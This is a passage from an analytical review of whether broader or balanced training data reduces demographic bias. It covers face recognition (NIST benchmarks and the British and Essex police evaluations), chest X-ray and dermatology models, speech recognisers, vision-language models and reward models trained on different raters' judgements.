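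Later training can undo what a face recognition network learned first. *Deep Learning for Face Recognition* (2019) examined which parts of a face networks relied on before and after fine-tuning on faces of a second race. Afterwards, a network concentrated on the nose and the centre of the face, much like a network trained only on the second race. The researchers advise fine-tuning only for a highly specific group of users, because it can make a network worse at recognising everyone else. Some adults who had been adopted from Korea into French families also came to recognise white faces better than Asian ones, but this does not show that people and networks forget in the same way.

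The usual protection is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Abudarham and Yovel (2025), in *A developmentally inspired computational model of face recognition*, tested a version that does not require keeping the old photographs. Because babies see a few people over and over, the researchers trained a network on up to ten characters from a television series, introduced gradually and with only two present at a time. A second network stored compressed descriptions of the characters' faces. When a character was absent, the second network generated new images of that person from these descriptions, and the first network trained on these images alongside the real photographs.

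Without replay, the network got worse at recognising the characters as their number grew. With replay, it did poorly at first because the generated faces were crude. Once it had six or more characters to learn, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a network trained on all of them at once. The same was true on strangers' faces, although both networks scored only about 70%.

A developer who still has group A's photographs can include them when adding group B's. Generated replay would be more useful to someone who has downloaded a pretrained network without its training data, but it needs a generator that already produces good faces of the people the network may stop recognizing. Abudarham and Yovel tested it on individuals and left the other-race effect to future work, so we don't yet know whether generated faces would preserve a network's accuracy on a whole group.

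## Does broader data close gaps in medicine, speech and world images?

In face recognition, adding a missing group to the training data usually improved accuracy on that group, but training on equal numbers from each group rarely made accuracy equal. Studies of medical images and everyday photographs have found much the same. Broader data helped most where a group had been scarce, and less where groups also differed in which diseases they had, how reliable their labels were or which hospital treated them.

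### Men and women in chest X-rays

For *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to detect 14 chest diseases, using a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. They varied the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points, while keeping the amount of data and the number of cases of each disease constant.

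Networks trained on one sex did worse on the other. When either sex made up only a quarter of the training images, average accuracy on that sex was still significantly lower than with equal numbers. A network trained on equal numbers of women and men was about as accurate on each sex as a network trained only on that sex, although its training data had half as many images of that sex. Either more images of the same sex would have helped little by then, or images of one sex helped the network with the other.

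Accuracy therefore improved for the worse-served sex and did not fall for the other. But Larrazabal and colleagues compared different training mixes, not accuracy on women with accuracy on men. They showed that balanced data undoes the loss of accuracy caused by imbalance, but not that it closes the gap between the sexes. They found the same pattern in a second collection of X-rays, but did not report testing a network trained on one collection on the other.

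The labels are a further concern because a program produced them from the text of radiologists' reports. If radiologists or the program missed a disease more often in women, the network would learn to miss it too, and balancing the images would not help. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), a review, reports that audits have found label errors in widely used X-ray collections. It also reports that newer foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, have gaps that can be wider for combined groups such as Black women.

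### Fairness at a second hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that is fair at one hospital stays fair at others. They trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from Boston and measured how often the networks missed a disease or declared a sick patient healthy, the errors most likely to delay treatment.

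With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged-heart cases differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Rebalancing the groups during training reduced such gaps in some cases. Group DRO, which trains for the worst-performing group, closed the gap with little loss of overall accuracy, as did training the network to produce features that do not reveal the patient's group.

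When the task was to identify healthy patients, networks with smaller gaps between groups in false reassurance had larger gaps in calibration. A network is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of disease, about 30% have it. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere much less reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, smaller gaps in Boston were only weakly associated with smaller gaps elsewhere. The researchers chose a new threshold for each dataset,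 so an outdated threshold is unlikely to explain these results.

Using a network in a new place can create a gap between groups. At Stanford, where its training data came from, one network wrongly classified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left it 3.2 points higher for women. The network had ordinary training, with no correction for such gaps, so the gap in Boston did not come from a correction that stopped working.

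A developer who cannot test at the new hospital has to choose a network using the data already available. Across 42 tests on outside data, choosing the network whose features contained the least information about a patient's group led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the network with the smallest gap on the original data.

These results suggest that a broad medical dataset needs a variety of hospitals as well as a variety of patients. The 2025 review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reports that specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly identifies as healthy, fell by up to 24% on outside data, and that training on data from several centres helped. Those figures cover patients as a whole, so they don't show whether such training also keeps the gaps between groups small.

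### Skin tone and skin disease

Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) report the best-known success for broader medical data in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*. They assembled photographs of skin conditions on light, medium and dark skin, with diagnoses confirmed by pathologists. The AUC of leading models was 29% to 40% lower on these images than in their original tests, according to an earlier version of the study, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021). Training methods designed to protect groups for which models perform worse could not correct the problem without diverse data. Fine-tuning on the new images closed the performance gap between light and dark skin.

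However, the collection has only 656 images, so a moderate gap could remain undetected. The result also comes from a single collection, and the X-ray studies are a reason to check whether it holds at other clinics.

Daneshjou and colleagues found that dermatologists, who often label training data, also did worse on dark skin. A much larger dataset that they label could therefore contain more wrong labels for darker-skinned patients. Pathology results avoid this problem, but they are harder to collect than a dermatologist's opinion of a photograph.

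Diseases can also look different on different skin. *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations* (2021) compared two models trained on equal numbers of images of the same two skin cancers, one on lighter skin and the other on darker skin. The lighter-skin model did better. The study suggests that the cancers may vary more in appearance on darker skin or stand out less from the skin around them. If they vary more, extra images of darker skin should help, but if they stand out less, better lighting or another kind of image might help more. The study had few images of darker skin, so its result may not replicate.

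More recent studies still find a gap. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found that AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. *Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports that the diagnostic accuracy of SkinGPT-4, a language-model system for skin disease, differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin, as judged by one dermatologist.

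The 2025 review attributes the difference to unbalanced training data, but a pooled difference cannot show the cause, because patients with darker skin may also have different diseases. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) notes that studies rarely report errors separately by skin type, which makes it hard to distinguish the effect of pigment from the effect of the mix of conditions.

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of disease and skin tone. They trained a simple classifier on features from four pretrained networks, which they left unchanged. They measured balanced accuracy, which counts each category equally. With a network trained on skin cancers, the classifier scored 0.62 on eight familiar kinds of growth. It scored only 0.21 on a seven-category collection dominated by unfamiliar conditions such as eczema and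 infections, where guessing would score 0.14.

On Daneshjou and colleagues' images, the difference between the best and worst skin-tone groups was only 0.10 to 0.18. One network did worst on the lightest group and another on the darkest. Each group had just 55 to 77 test images, so chance alone would typically put the best and worst about 0.10 apart even if the true accuracy were 60% in all three. The study is good evidence that unfamiliar diseases cause large errors, but its groups are too small to measure the effect of skin tone precisely.

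Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a different system in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*. The system's errors were associated with certain conditions but not with patients' demographics. When the researchers resampled one new dataset to match the mix of conditions in the development data, accuracy on it rose from 71% to 79%. Resampling didn't improve the model for any patient, but it showed that the different mix of conditions contributed to the errors. A clinic whose patients have both darker skin and different diseases may need images of those diseases as much as images of dark skin.

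Kunwor and colleagues found that a network does not need many such images if it already has suitable features. With ten labelled examples per category, a network pretrained on a wide range of skin conditions scored 0.41, while the cancer network scored 0.19.

### Speech recognition

In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial speech recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and inserted words divided by the words the person said. It averaged 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

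Average error rates understate how often the transcripts were useless. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that the recognisers got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the samples from Black speakers and in fewer than 2% of those from white speakers. Error rates were highest for Black men, and the gap was wider for people who used more African American Vernacular English.

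Which data would help depends on the cause of the gap. These recognisers combined an acoustic model, which interprets sounds, with a language model, which predicts likely words. The gap was equally large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so grammar and vocabulary could not explain it. Teaching slides from the University of Washington also report that African American Vernacular English was no harder for the language models to predict, which leaves pronunciation as the likely cause. If so, adding written examples of the dialect would do little, and developers would need recordings of its speakers, transcribed by people who understand them.

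Koenecke and colleagues recommended more diverse training data of this kind, which is a plausible remedy. But they tested finished products and did not retrain them, so they did not measure how much of the gap it would close. The error rates are also from the recognisers of 2020, and today's may be different.

### Photographs from around the world

Vision-language models learn from web images and the text that accompanies them. A trained model can label a photograph by choosing the description that fits it best. Developers have often kept only pairs with English text, which also removes many images from outside the English-speaking world.

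Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, measured the harm from filtering training data to English. They trained each model on ten billion image-text pairs, with text in English only, in all languages, or in all languages and machine-translated into English. One test used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 63 countries, with each household's income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of items in the poorest homes and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap was 27.4 points.

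Accuracy rose most on photographs from the poorest households, but it fell on Dollar Street photographs from North America and Europe, as did scores on two standard tests with mostly Western images. Removing the filter alone raised overall accuracy on Dollar Street only from 48.5% to 48.8%, while removing it and translating the captions raised accuracy to 50.0%. The test used English labels, so a model could make better use of foreign images once their captions were in English too.

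Pouget and colleagues also varied when the models trained on each kind of data. The table gives accuracy on landmarks from 84 countries and on ImageNet, one of the standard tests.

| Training data | World landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 43.8% | 70.4% |
| Translated global data only | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Equal parts, mixed throughout | 48.3% | 69.7% |
| First half English, second half global | 48.3% | 68.1% |
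| First half global, second half English | 45.3% | 70.7% |

The data a model saw last had the most influence. Mixing gave the best compromise, since it matched the landmark score of the model that switched to global data halfway and scored 1.6 points higher on ImageNet. The landmark test has only 1,542 photographs, so differences of about a point on it may be due to chance.

A year later, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether more data alone would help. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), they trained models on one billion, ten billion or 100 billion different image-text pairs, without filtering for language or quality. Every model processed 100 billion pairs in total, so those with smaller datasets were trained on the same pairs repeatedly. Their results on Dollar Street give little support for their conclusion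 that the largest dataset reduced disparities in performance.

| Model size | Poorest homes, 10 billion pairs | Poorest homes, 100 billion | Richest homes, 10 billion | Richest homes, 100 billion | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31.6% | 32.0% | 61.5% | 61.0% | −0.9 |
| Medium | 35.7% | 33.7% | 65.5% | 64.1% | +0.6 |
| Large | 33.9% | 34.1% | 66.9% | 66.1% | −0.9 |

Training on ten times as much data barely changed accuracy in the poorest homes, except in the medium model, where it fell by two points. In the large model, the gap between the richest and poorest homes narrowed slightly, mostly because accuracy fell in the richest homes.

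Results were more encouraging in a second test, which used photographs of common objects from six world regions. The accuracy gap between the best and worst regions narrowed at all three model sizes. In the medium model it fell from 4.0 points to 2.8, mainly because accuracy on African images rose by 1.7 points. Accuracy on European images also rose slightly.

The largest improvements came on a different task, guessing where a photograph was taken. With ten examples from each country, the medium model's accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 35.9% to 41.7%, but the same model had become worse at recognising objects in the poorest homes.

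Wang and colleagues also projected that, with longer training, the large model's error on Dollar Street would level off at about 44%, whichever of the three datasets it was trained on. This apparent floor is an extrapolation, and part of it may come from the test itself. Pouget and colleagues note that Dollar Street's object labels overlap, so the test can mark a reasonable answer wrong.

The benefit from scale was clearer for languages. In the large model, the average error in matching images with captions fell from 73.7% to 70.9% for seven languages that are rare online, and from 43.1% to 41.8% for more common ones, so the gap narrowed a little. But the error for Maori, which made up only 0.001% of the data (about a million of 100 billion pairs), stayed at about 99%. Raising each rare language's share to 1% considerably improved the average results for the rare languages, but slightly worsened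 results for the common ones.

Filtering for quality can undo some of these gains. Wang and colleagues used an existing model to keep only pairs whose image and text seemed to match well. This improved results on standard Western tests but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity, even compared with an unfiltered English dataset of the same size.

### Balancing men and women in captioned images

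Balancing data can improve one measure and worsen another, even when the data come from the same source. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 vision-language models to study gender stereotypes. Their program removed about 10% of the training pairs so that men and women appeared equally often and occupations were no longer associated with either gender.

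In one test, the researchers showed a model a photograph of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation, such as nurse. For the most stereotyped occupation, balancing the training data reduced the difference in how often the model chose each sex from 38.8 points to 29.9 on one set of faces, and it also reduced the difference on two other sets. More data of the same kind would probably not have had this effect. In Wang and colleagues' later study, models given an unrelated image chose the label "male" over "female" about 85% of the time, whether they had trained on one billion pairs or 100 billion.

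Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried removing the link between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases. Models then showed less preference for "man" over "woman" on unrelated images, but a stronger association between gender and occupation than after simple balancing. They suspect that the program could not satisfy all the constraints at once.

The timing of balanced data mattered for only one of these biases. The preference for "man" on unrelated images depended on the data the model saw last, even when that data made up only a tenth of its training. The association with occupations depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of whether that part came first or last.

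Balancing also made the models better at classifying images but worse at matching photographs with captions, because the program had removed many images of people. People rarely appear in the classification tests but appear in more than 40% of the photographs in one of the caption tests. When the researchers used better-matched image and text pairs and a newer training method, balancing improved performance on both tasks. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the share of photographs for which the model ranked a correct caption among its top five rose from 86.0% to 87.1%.

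## Have face recognition systems in use lost the errors or moved them?

Researchers who train their own networks know which faces they used, but companies that sell face recognition rarely disclose this. Outsiders therefore have to test finished products and infer the role of the training data from the errors. These tests show that the best systems now make far fewer mistakes than their predecessors, but false matches are still much more common for some groups than for others. Operators can make false matches rare for everyone by raising the threshold for a match, but the system then misses more of the people they are looking for.

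### Algorithms from different countries

In 2011 Phillips and colleagues compared face recognition algorithms from Western and East Asian countries. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces than on East Asian ones, and the East Asian algorithms did the opposite. This is an other-race effect in the strict sense, because which faces were recognized better depended on where the algorithm came from.

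Grother and colleagues found a similar pattern at NIST in 2019, when they ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms on 18.27 million photographs from US mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. On good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. Rates for people from some countries were 100 times those for people from others. But some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues report this reversal only for East Asian faces, so it does not show that the Chinese algorithms had more even error rates across all groups.

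A developer's location is a rough guide to its training data. A Chinese company probably has easier access to photographs of East Asian people, but it can also download public collections of celebrity photographs, and an American company can collect photographs from anywhere. Location may also affect which customers' faces a company uses to test and adjust its product. The pattern is consistent with laboratory experiments in which researchers chose the training faces, but it does not show how much of a commercial system's gap comes from its data.

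### False matches at one threshold

NIST still runs these tests. It currently gives each algorithm one fixed threshold, at which about 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people wrongly match overall. It then measures the false match rate in 50 groups, defined by five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes, comparing people only with others in their own group. One of its summary measures is the highest group rate divided by the lowest.

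The Federation of American Scientists took the following ratios from NIST's results as of March 2025.

| Algorithms | Groups compared | Ratio of false match rates |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate algorithm | West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 | 358 |
| Average of the ten most accurate | West Africans and Eastern Europeans | 23 |
| Average of the ten most accurate | Women and men | 4.6 |
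| Average of the ten most accurate | People over 65 and people aged 20 to 35 | 2.9 |

For the most accurate algorithm, the false match rate ranged from about one in 15,000 in the best group to about one in 50 in the worst. At a passport gate with the same threshold, about one in 50 older West African women who tried to use another such woman's passport would get through.

The ratio of 358 probably overstates the typical difference between groups. It compares the two most extreme of 50 groups, some with few photographs, so chance can inflate it. Wrong names on visa photographs can also make a correct match look false, and these errors may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that the ratio between racial groups is about 1.5 in practice. The average of 23 is harder to attribute to chance, because it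 covers ten algorithms and much larger groups.

In NIST's tests on good photographs, the rate of missed matches fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. The overall false match rate stayed the same because NIST sets each new algorithm's threshold to produce that rate, and the false matches can remain as unevenly spread across groups as before. An operator can instead use a more accurate algorithm with a stricter threshold to get fewer false matches.

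The Federation of American Scientists also compared successive versions of leading algorithms since 2018. Some became much more even across groups, while others made no progress or became less even. Developers can therefore reduce the gap, but making an algorithm more accurate does not always reduce it.

### Missed matches and photography

False matches occur even with pristine photographs. False non-matches depend strongly on the photograph, and poor lighting of dark skin is one cause. According to NIST, a camera may also overexpose fair skin, and one that does not adjust for height will photograph very tall or very short people at an angle.

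Grother and colleagues' results support the distinction. False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, but false non-match rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. The groups with the highest false non-match rates also varied with the quality of the photographs. On standardised mugshots, African American and white people had the lowest rates. On poorer photographs from border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Better cameras and lighting at the crossings might shrink that gap without any change to the training data.

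### Who is in the gallery

When a system searches a gallery, its errors also depend on who is in it. Suppose that a person has a chance $m$ of falsely matching any one stranger from their own group, and that the gallery contains $N$ such strangers. The chance of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - m)^N \approx Nm$$

when $Nm$ is small. Doubling the number of people from a group in the gallery therefore roughly doubles that group's false matches, even if the algorithm stays the same.

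In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, one algorithm produced false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women, and for West African women about 19 times as often. The gallery held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all the false matches were within the same group, adjusting for group size changes the ratios to about 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women. The algorithm would then be about equally poor at telling apart women within each of these two groups, and most of the tenfold difference between them would come from the larger number of East Asian women in the gallery.

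The choice of whom to scan also affects who is falsely accused. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, mainly in disproportionately non-white neighbourhoods. Even an algorithm with equal error rates across groups would have produced more false accusations against the people it scanned most. According to the Federation of American Scientists, regulators also found higher false match rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities.

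### The British police database

British police can compare a suspect's face with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. In December 2025, the Home Office published tests of the search tool by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute. At a low match threshold, the tool gave false positives for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that this was almost 100 times the rate for white women.

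Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024 from an earlier review by the same laboratory. The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, according to its documents. However, the share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

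A possible match may be the wrong person, so some of the searches that now returned nothing would previously have returned only innocent people. The fall to 14% therefore does not measure how many useful leads the forces lost. To judge whether the higher threshold was justified, the council would have needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct.

The Home Office points out that trained officers review every possible match. Officers can catch mistakes, but the algorithm selects people who look like the suspect, and those are the people officers are most likely to mistake for the suspect. Grother and colleagues also cite evidence that reviewers' accuracy depends on their own demographic group and that of the faces they review. Officers who are worse at telling apart faces of another race (the other-race effect) could therefore let through more of the false matches that a biased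 algorithm produces.

The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the laboratory found settings with high accuracy and no significant variation between groups. This result depends on police using those settings, which they can change as a matter of operational policy. The old tool had a threshold at which the bias was much smaller, but police stopped using that threshold within about a month.

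### The Essex trial

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. Essex Police commissioned Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey at the University of Cambridge to study its system. *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (2026) describes their results. They had 188 actors walk past cameras on police vans during real deployments in Chelmsford. At the force's threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

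Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, reported that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than participants from other ethnic groups. It was also more likely to identify men than women. A news article, *Algorithm bias halts Essex Police facial recognition trial* (2026), reported that the system was 27% more likely to identify Black participants correctly than everyone else, and 31% more likely than white participants. Since about a quarter of the participants were Black, these ratios would mean the system found roughly 60% of Black people on the watchlist and 46% of white people.

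False matches were rare, but four of the six people the system misidentified were Black. If each misidentified person had a one in four chance of being Black, the probability that at least four of the six would be Black is about 4%. Bland and Verrey called the result unlikely to be due to chance alone. But with so few errors, one person makes a large difference. If only three had been Black, the probability of at least that many would have been 17%.

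Wilding and Booth mention over-training on Black faces as a possible reason for the higher rate of correct matches, but they give no evidence for it. Extra training on Black faces could help a network recognise the same Black person in two photographs, but it should also help it tell different Black people apart, which would reduce false matches. An algorithm that gives higher scores to all pairs of Black faces would produce more correct matches and more false ones at a fixed threshold. That would explain both of the Cambridge results without over-training.

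### A second test of the same algorithm

Essex Police also had the National Physical Laboratory test the force's algorithm, Corsight's Apollo 4. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used video of 401 actors and police cadets walking through crowds in London and Cardiff. Researchers compared their faces with a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs of other people. The watchlist had roughly equal numbers from six groups, so an unbalanced watchlist cannot explain the gaps they found. To measure correct matches, they added the participants' own photographs.

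| Threshold | Correct matches, everyone | Correct matches, Black men | Correct matches, white men | False alerts, Black women | False alerts, white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 99% | 94% | 10.24% | 0.24% |
| 50 | 92% | 96% | 89% | 2.67% | 0% |
| 55 | 89% | 94% | 86% | 0.83% | 0% |
| 60 | 87% | 92% | 83% | 0.33% | 0% |
| 63 | 83% | 87% | 80% | 0% | 0% |

False alerts would be much rarer in ordinary use because watchlists are smaller. The laboratory expects a tenth as many with a watchlist of 18,000 and a hundredth as many with one of 1,800, which is close to the size of the lists in Essex.

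At a threshold of 55, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between groups, but this is weak evidence that false alerts were equally common. There were only seven false alerts, five for the same Black woman, one for a Black man and one for an Asian man. At 50, there were 21 false alerts, none for a white person, and the differences were significant. Raising the threshold from 50 to 55 made false alerts rarer, but there is no sign that it spread them more evenly.

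The evidence on correct matches is also less clear than "not significant" suggests. Black men had the highest rate, at 55, and white men the lowest. Essex Police says Black men also had the highest rate in the Cambridge study. The difference between the two groups is about three times its standard error, which would normally count as strong evidence. But picking the highest and lowest of six groups after seeing the results exaggerates the difference, and a test of all six together gave a p-value of 0.15. More Black participants also attended on the day when the cameras worked best, which accounts for some of their higher rate.

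The system found 89% of people on the watchlist in this test, compared with 51% in Essex at the same threshold. One likely reason is that the laboratory used watchlist photographs taken on the same day as the video, whereas police photographs can be years old. When most matches are easy, a system's results can differ less between groups, so the small gaps found in the laboratory may be larger on the street.

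### What a threshold can fix

The two studies led to different advice about the threshold. Bland and Verrey suggested setting it below 55, which might narrow the gap in correct matches. In the laboratory's data, lowering it to 40 cut the difference between Black and white men from almost eight points to about four and a half, but the difference between Black and white people overall stayed at 3.2 points. False alerts for Black women also became 12 times as common. A lower threshold could therefore narrow a gap in correct matches while widening one in false alerts.

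Raising the threshold from 55 to 63 eliminated all false alerts in the test, but the system also missed about six more of every 100 people on the watchlist. It missed more people in every group, so the change replaced false alerts with missed matches.

The laboratory calls a system equitable if any significant difference between groups is too small to matter in practice. Police guidance suggests fewer than one false alert per 1,000 people. At a threshold of 50, the expected false alert rate for Black women is about one in 3,700 with a watchlist of 1,800, which meets that limit, but one in 370 with a watchlist of 18,000, which exceeds it. This standard limits the error rate for the worst-affected group without requiring equal rates, so an algorithm can pass even if nearly all of its few false alerts are for people in one group.

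A threshold that is safe for one algorithm may not be safe for another, because each developer uses its own scale. Biometric Update reports that Essex Police had planned to use a threshold of "0.6 or above" to keep false matches evenly spread across groups, but that figure came from tests of a different company's algorithm. A new version of the same algorithm can also change the scale, so police need to repeat the tests after an update.

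Essex Police stopped using the system after August 2025 and resumed in April 2026, with the threshold still at 55. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) explains that the national police scientific adviser had advised against a higher threshold because the system would miss more offenders. The adviser also thought that a threshold of 51 would add too many false alerts for a 1.7% gain in identifications.

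### When being recognised is a burden

In most uses of face recognition, such as unlocking a phone, people want the system to recognise them. On a police watchlist, a correct match can lead to arrest, so the group the system recognises most accurately may bear the greatest burden. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender who went past the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black.

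Suppose 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted white people walk past the cameras. At the rates implied by the Essex figures, the system would identify 60 of the Black people and 46 of the white people, so 14 more Black people than white people would face arrest. If everyone on the list were instead a missing person in danger, police would find 14 more Black people than white people. Essex watchlists include both wanted and missing people, so the same gap can harm some members of a group and benefit others.

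A developer could close this gap by making the system find 60 people in each group, or only 46 in each. The second option is a form of levelling down, since police would find fewer wanted and missing people in one group and no more in the other. It would still remove the unequal risk of arrest, so people who care most about equal treatment by the police might prefer it to leaving the gap.

It is unclear which of these the supplier has attempted. Essex Police says the supplier has reduced the disparity, while ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), from a local advisory body, say it made adjustments "to reduce the rate of TPIR", meaning the rate of correct matches. Neither source gives each group's rate before and after the change.

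Records from ordinary use cannot show whether the errors have disappeared or moved. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, reports four false alerts among about 2.6 million faces in 76 Essex deployments. False alerts are therefore rare, but four are too few to compare groups. The force also reviewed its past alerts and arrests and found no disparity, but it told ecda that it cannot determine whom the algorithm missed, because the system deletes faces that do not match the watchlist. To find out whether the gap in correct matches has closed, the force would need to repeat the trial with people it knows are on the list.

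## Does a more diverse pool of raters change what models favour?

Outsiders who test reward models face much the same problem as those who test commercial face recognition. They can see whose opinions a published model's scores match, but developers often disclose little about who supplied the ratings. Most studies have therefore not varied the raters. They can show that a reward model fits some groups better than others, but to find out how much the raters contribute to that difference, researchers need to train similar models on different people's ratings.

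### Whose opinions reward models match

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven openly available reward models with the answers people gave in surveys. The main source was a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls, with answers from 60 groups that differed in traits such as age, income, religion and party. The comparison had three steps:

1. Pair a survey question with each possible answer in turn, and record the reward $r$ for each pair.
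2. Convert the rewards into shares that add up to one, so that answer $c$ gets $e^{r(c)}$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the answers.
3. Compare these shares with the proportions of a group that chose each answer, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

The choice of reward model affected the score more than the choice of group did. On PRISM, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. But the models tended to rank groups similarly. On the US polls, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. On average, the models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views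 ranked low.

The shared order could come from similar training data, but the method could also produce some of it. A reward model that scores every answer about equally gives each a nearly equal share, so it will appear to match groups whose members disagree. On a yes-or-no question, such a model would score 0.9 against a group that split 60 to 40 and 0.6 against a group that split 90 to 10, whichever answer the second group preferred. People with strong political views probably give more uniform answers, which might explain part of their low ranking. Elle collected most of the data in late 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

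Describing a group to an already trained reward model had little effect, and most models matched the group better without the description. Elle tried three kinds of prompt, including a short biography ("I was born as a female") and an instruction to answer as a member of the group.

### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, did change the raters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and asked each to rate five chatbot answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. All the prompts were about gender. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, so that raters would see some objectionable ones.

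Men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, which normally gives differences in odds, so average scores probably differed by much less.

The researchers then trained separate copies of the same model on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on preferences without a separate reward model, and repeated the experiment with seven language models.

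| Ratings compared | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's and men's | Toxicity | 3.4 points better with women's ratings |
| Liberals' and conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points better with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points better with white participants' ratings |

The choice of raters therefore changed the models slightly. "Better" is also hard to interpret, because the groups disagreed about which answers were emotionally aware. Black participants had given the original answers higher marks. Raters who approve of most answers provide fewer bad examples for training to move away from, which could explain the smaller improvement. The smaller improvement does not show that Black users would find the resulting model less emotionally aware.

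The experiment also did not compare a narrow pool with a broad one, because each model learned from only one of two contrasting groups. The results therefore do not show whether a model trained on both groups would fall between the two models or suit both groups reasonably well. Chakraborty and colleagues did vary the mix, and found that equal numbers helped the minority a great deal, but they used GPT-4 in place of human raters.

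Ali and colleagues report that technical choices had stronger effects than the raters' demographics. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a two-point scale. But these are relative differences, while the differences between groups are in percentage points, so they cannot be compared directly. For example, if majority voting had reduced toxicity by 4 points, keeping every rating would have reduced it by about 6.1 points. That 2.1-point difference would be smaller than the 3.4-point difference between women's and men's ratings.

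Some of the benefit of keeping every rating, rather than taking a majority vote, may also have come from having three times as many examples. That approach left 5,475 toxicity ratings to learn from, whereas a majority vote leaves at most one label for each of the 1,761 answers.

### When the candidate answers are all alike

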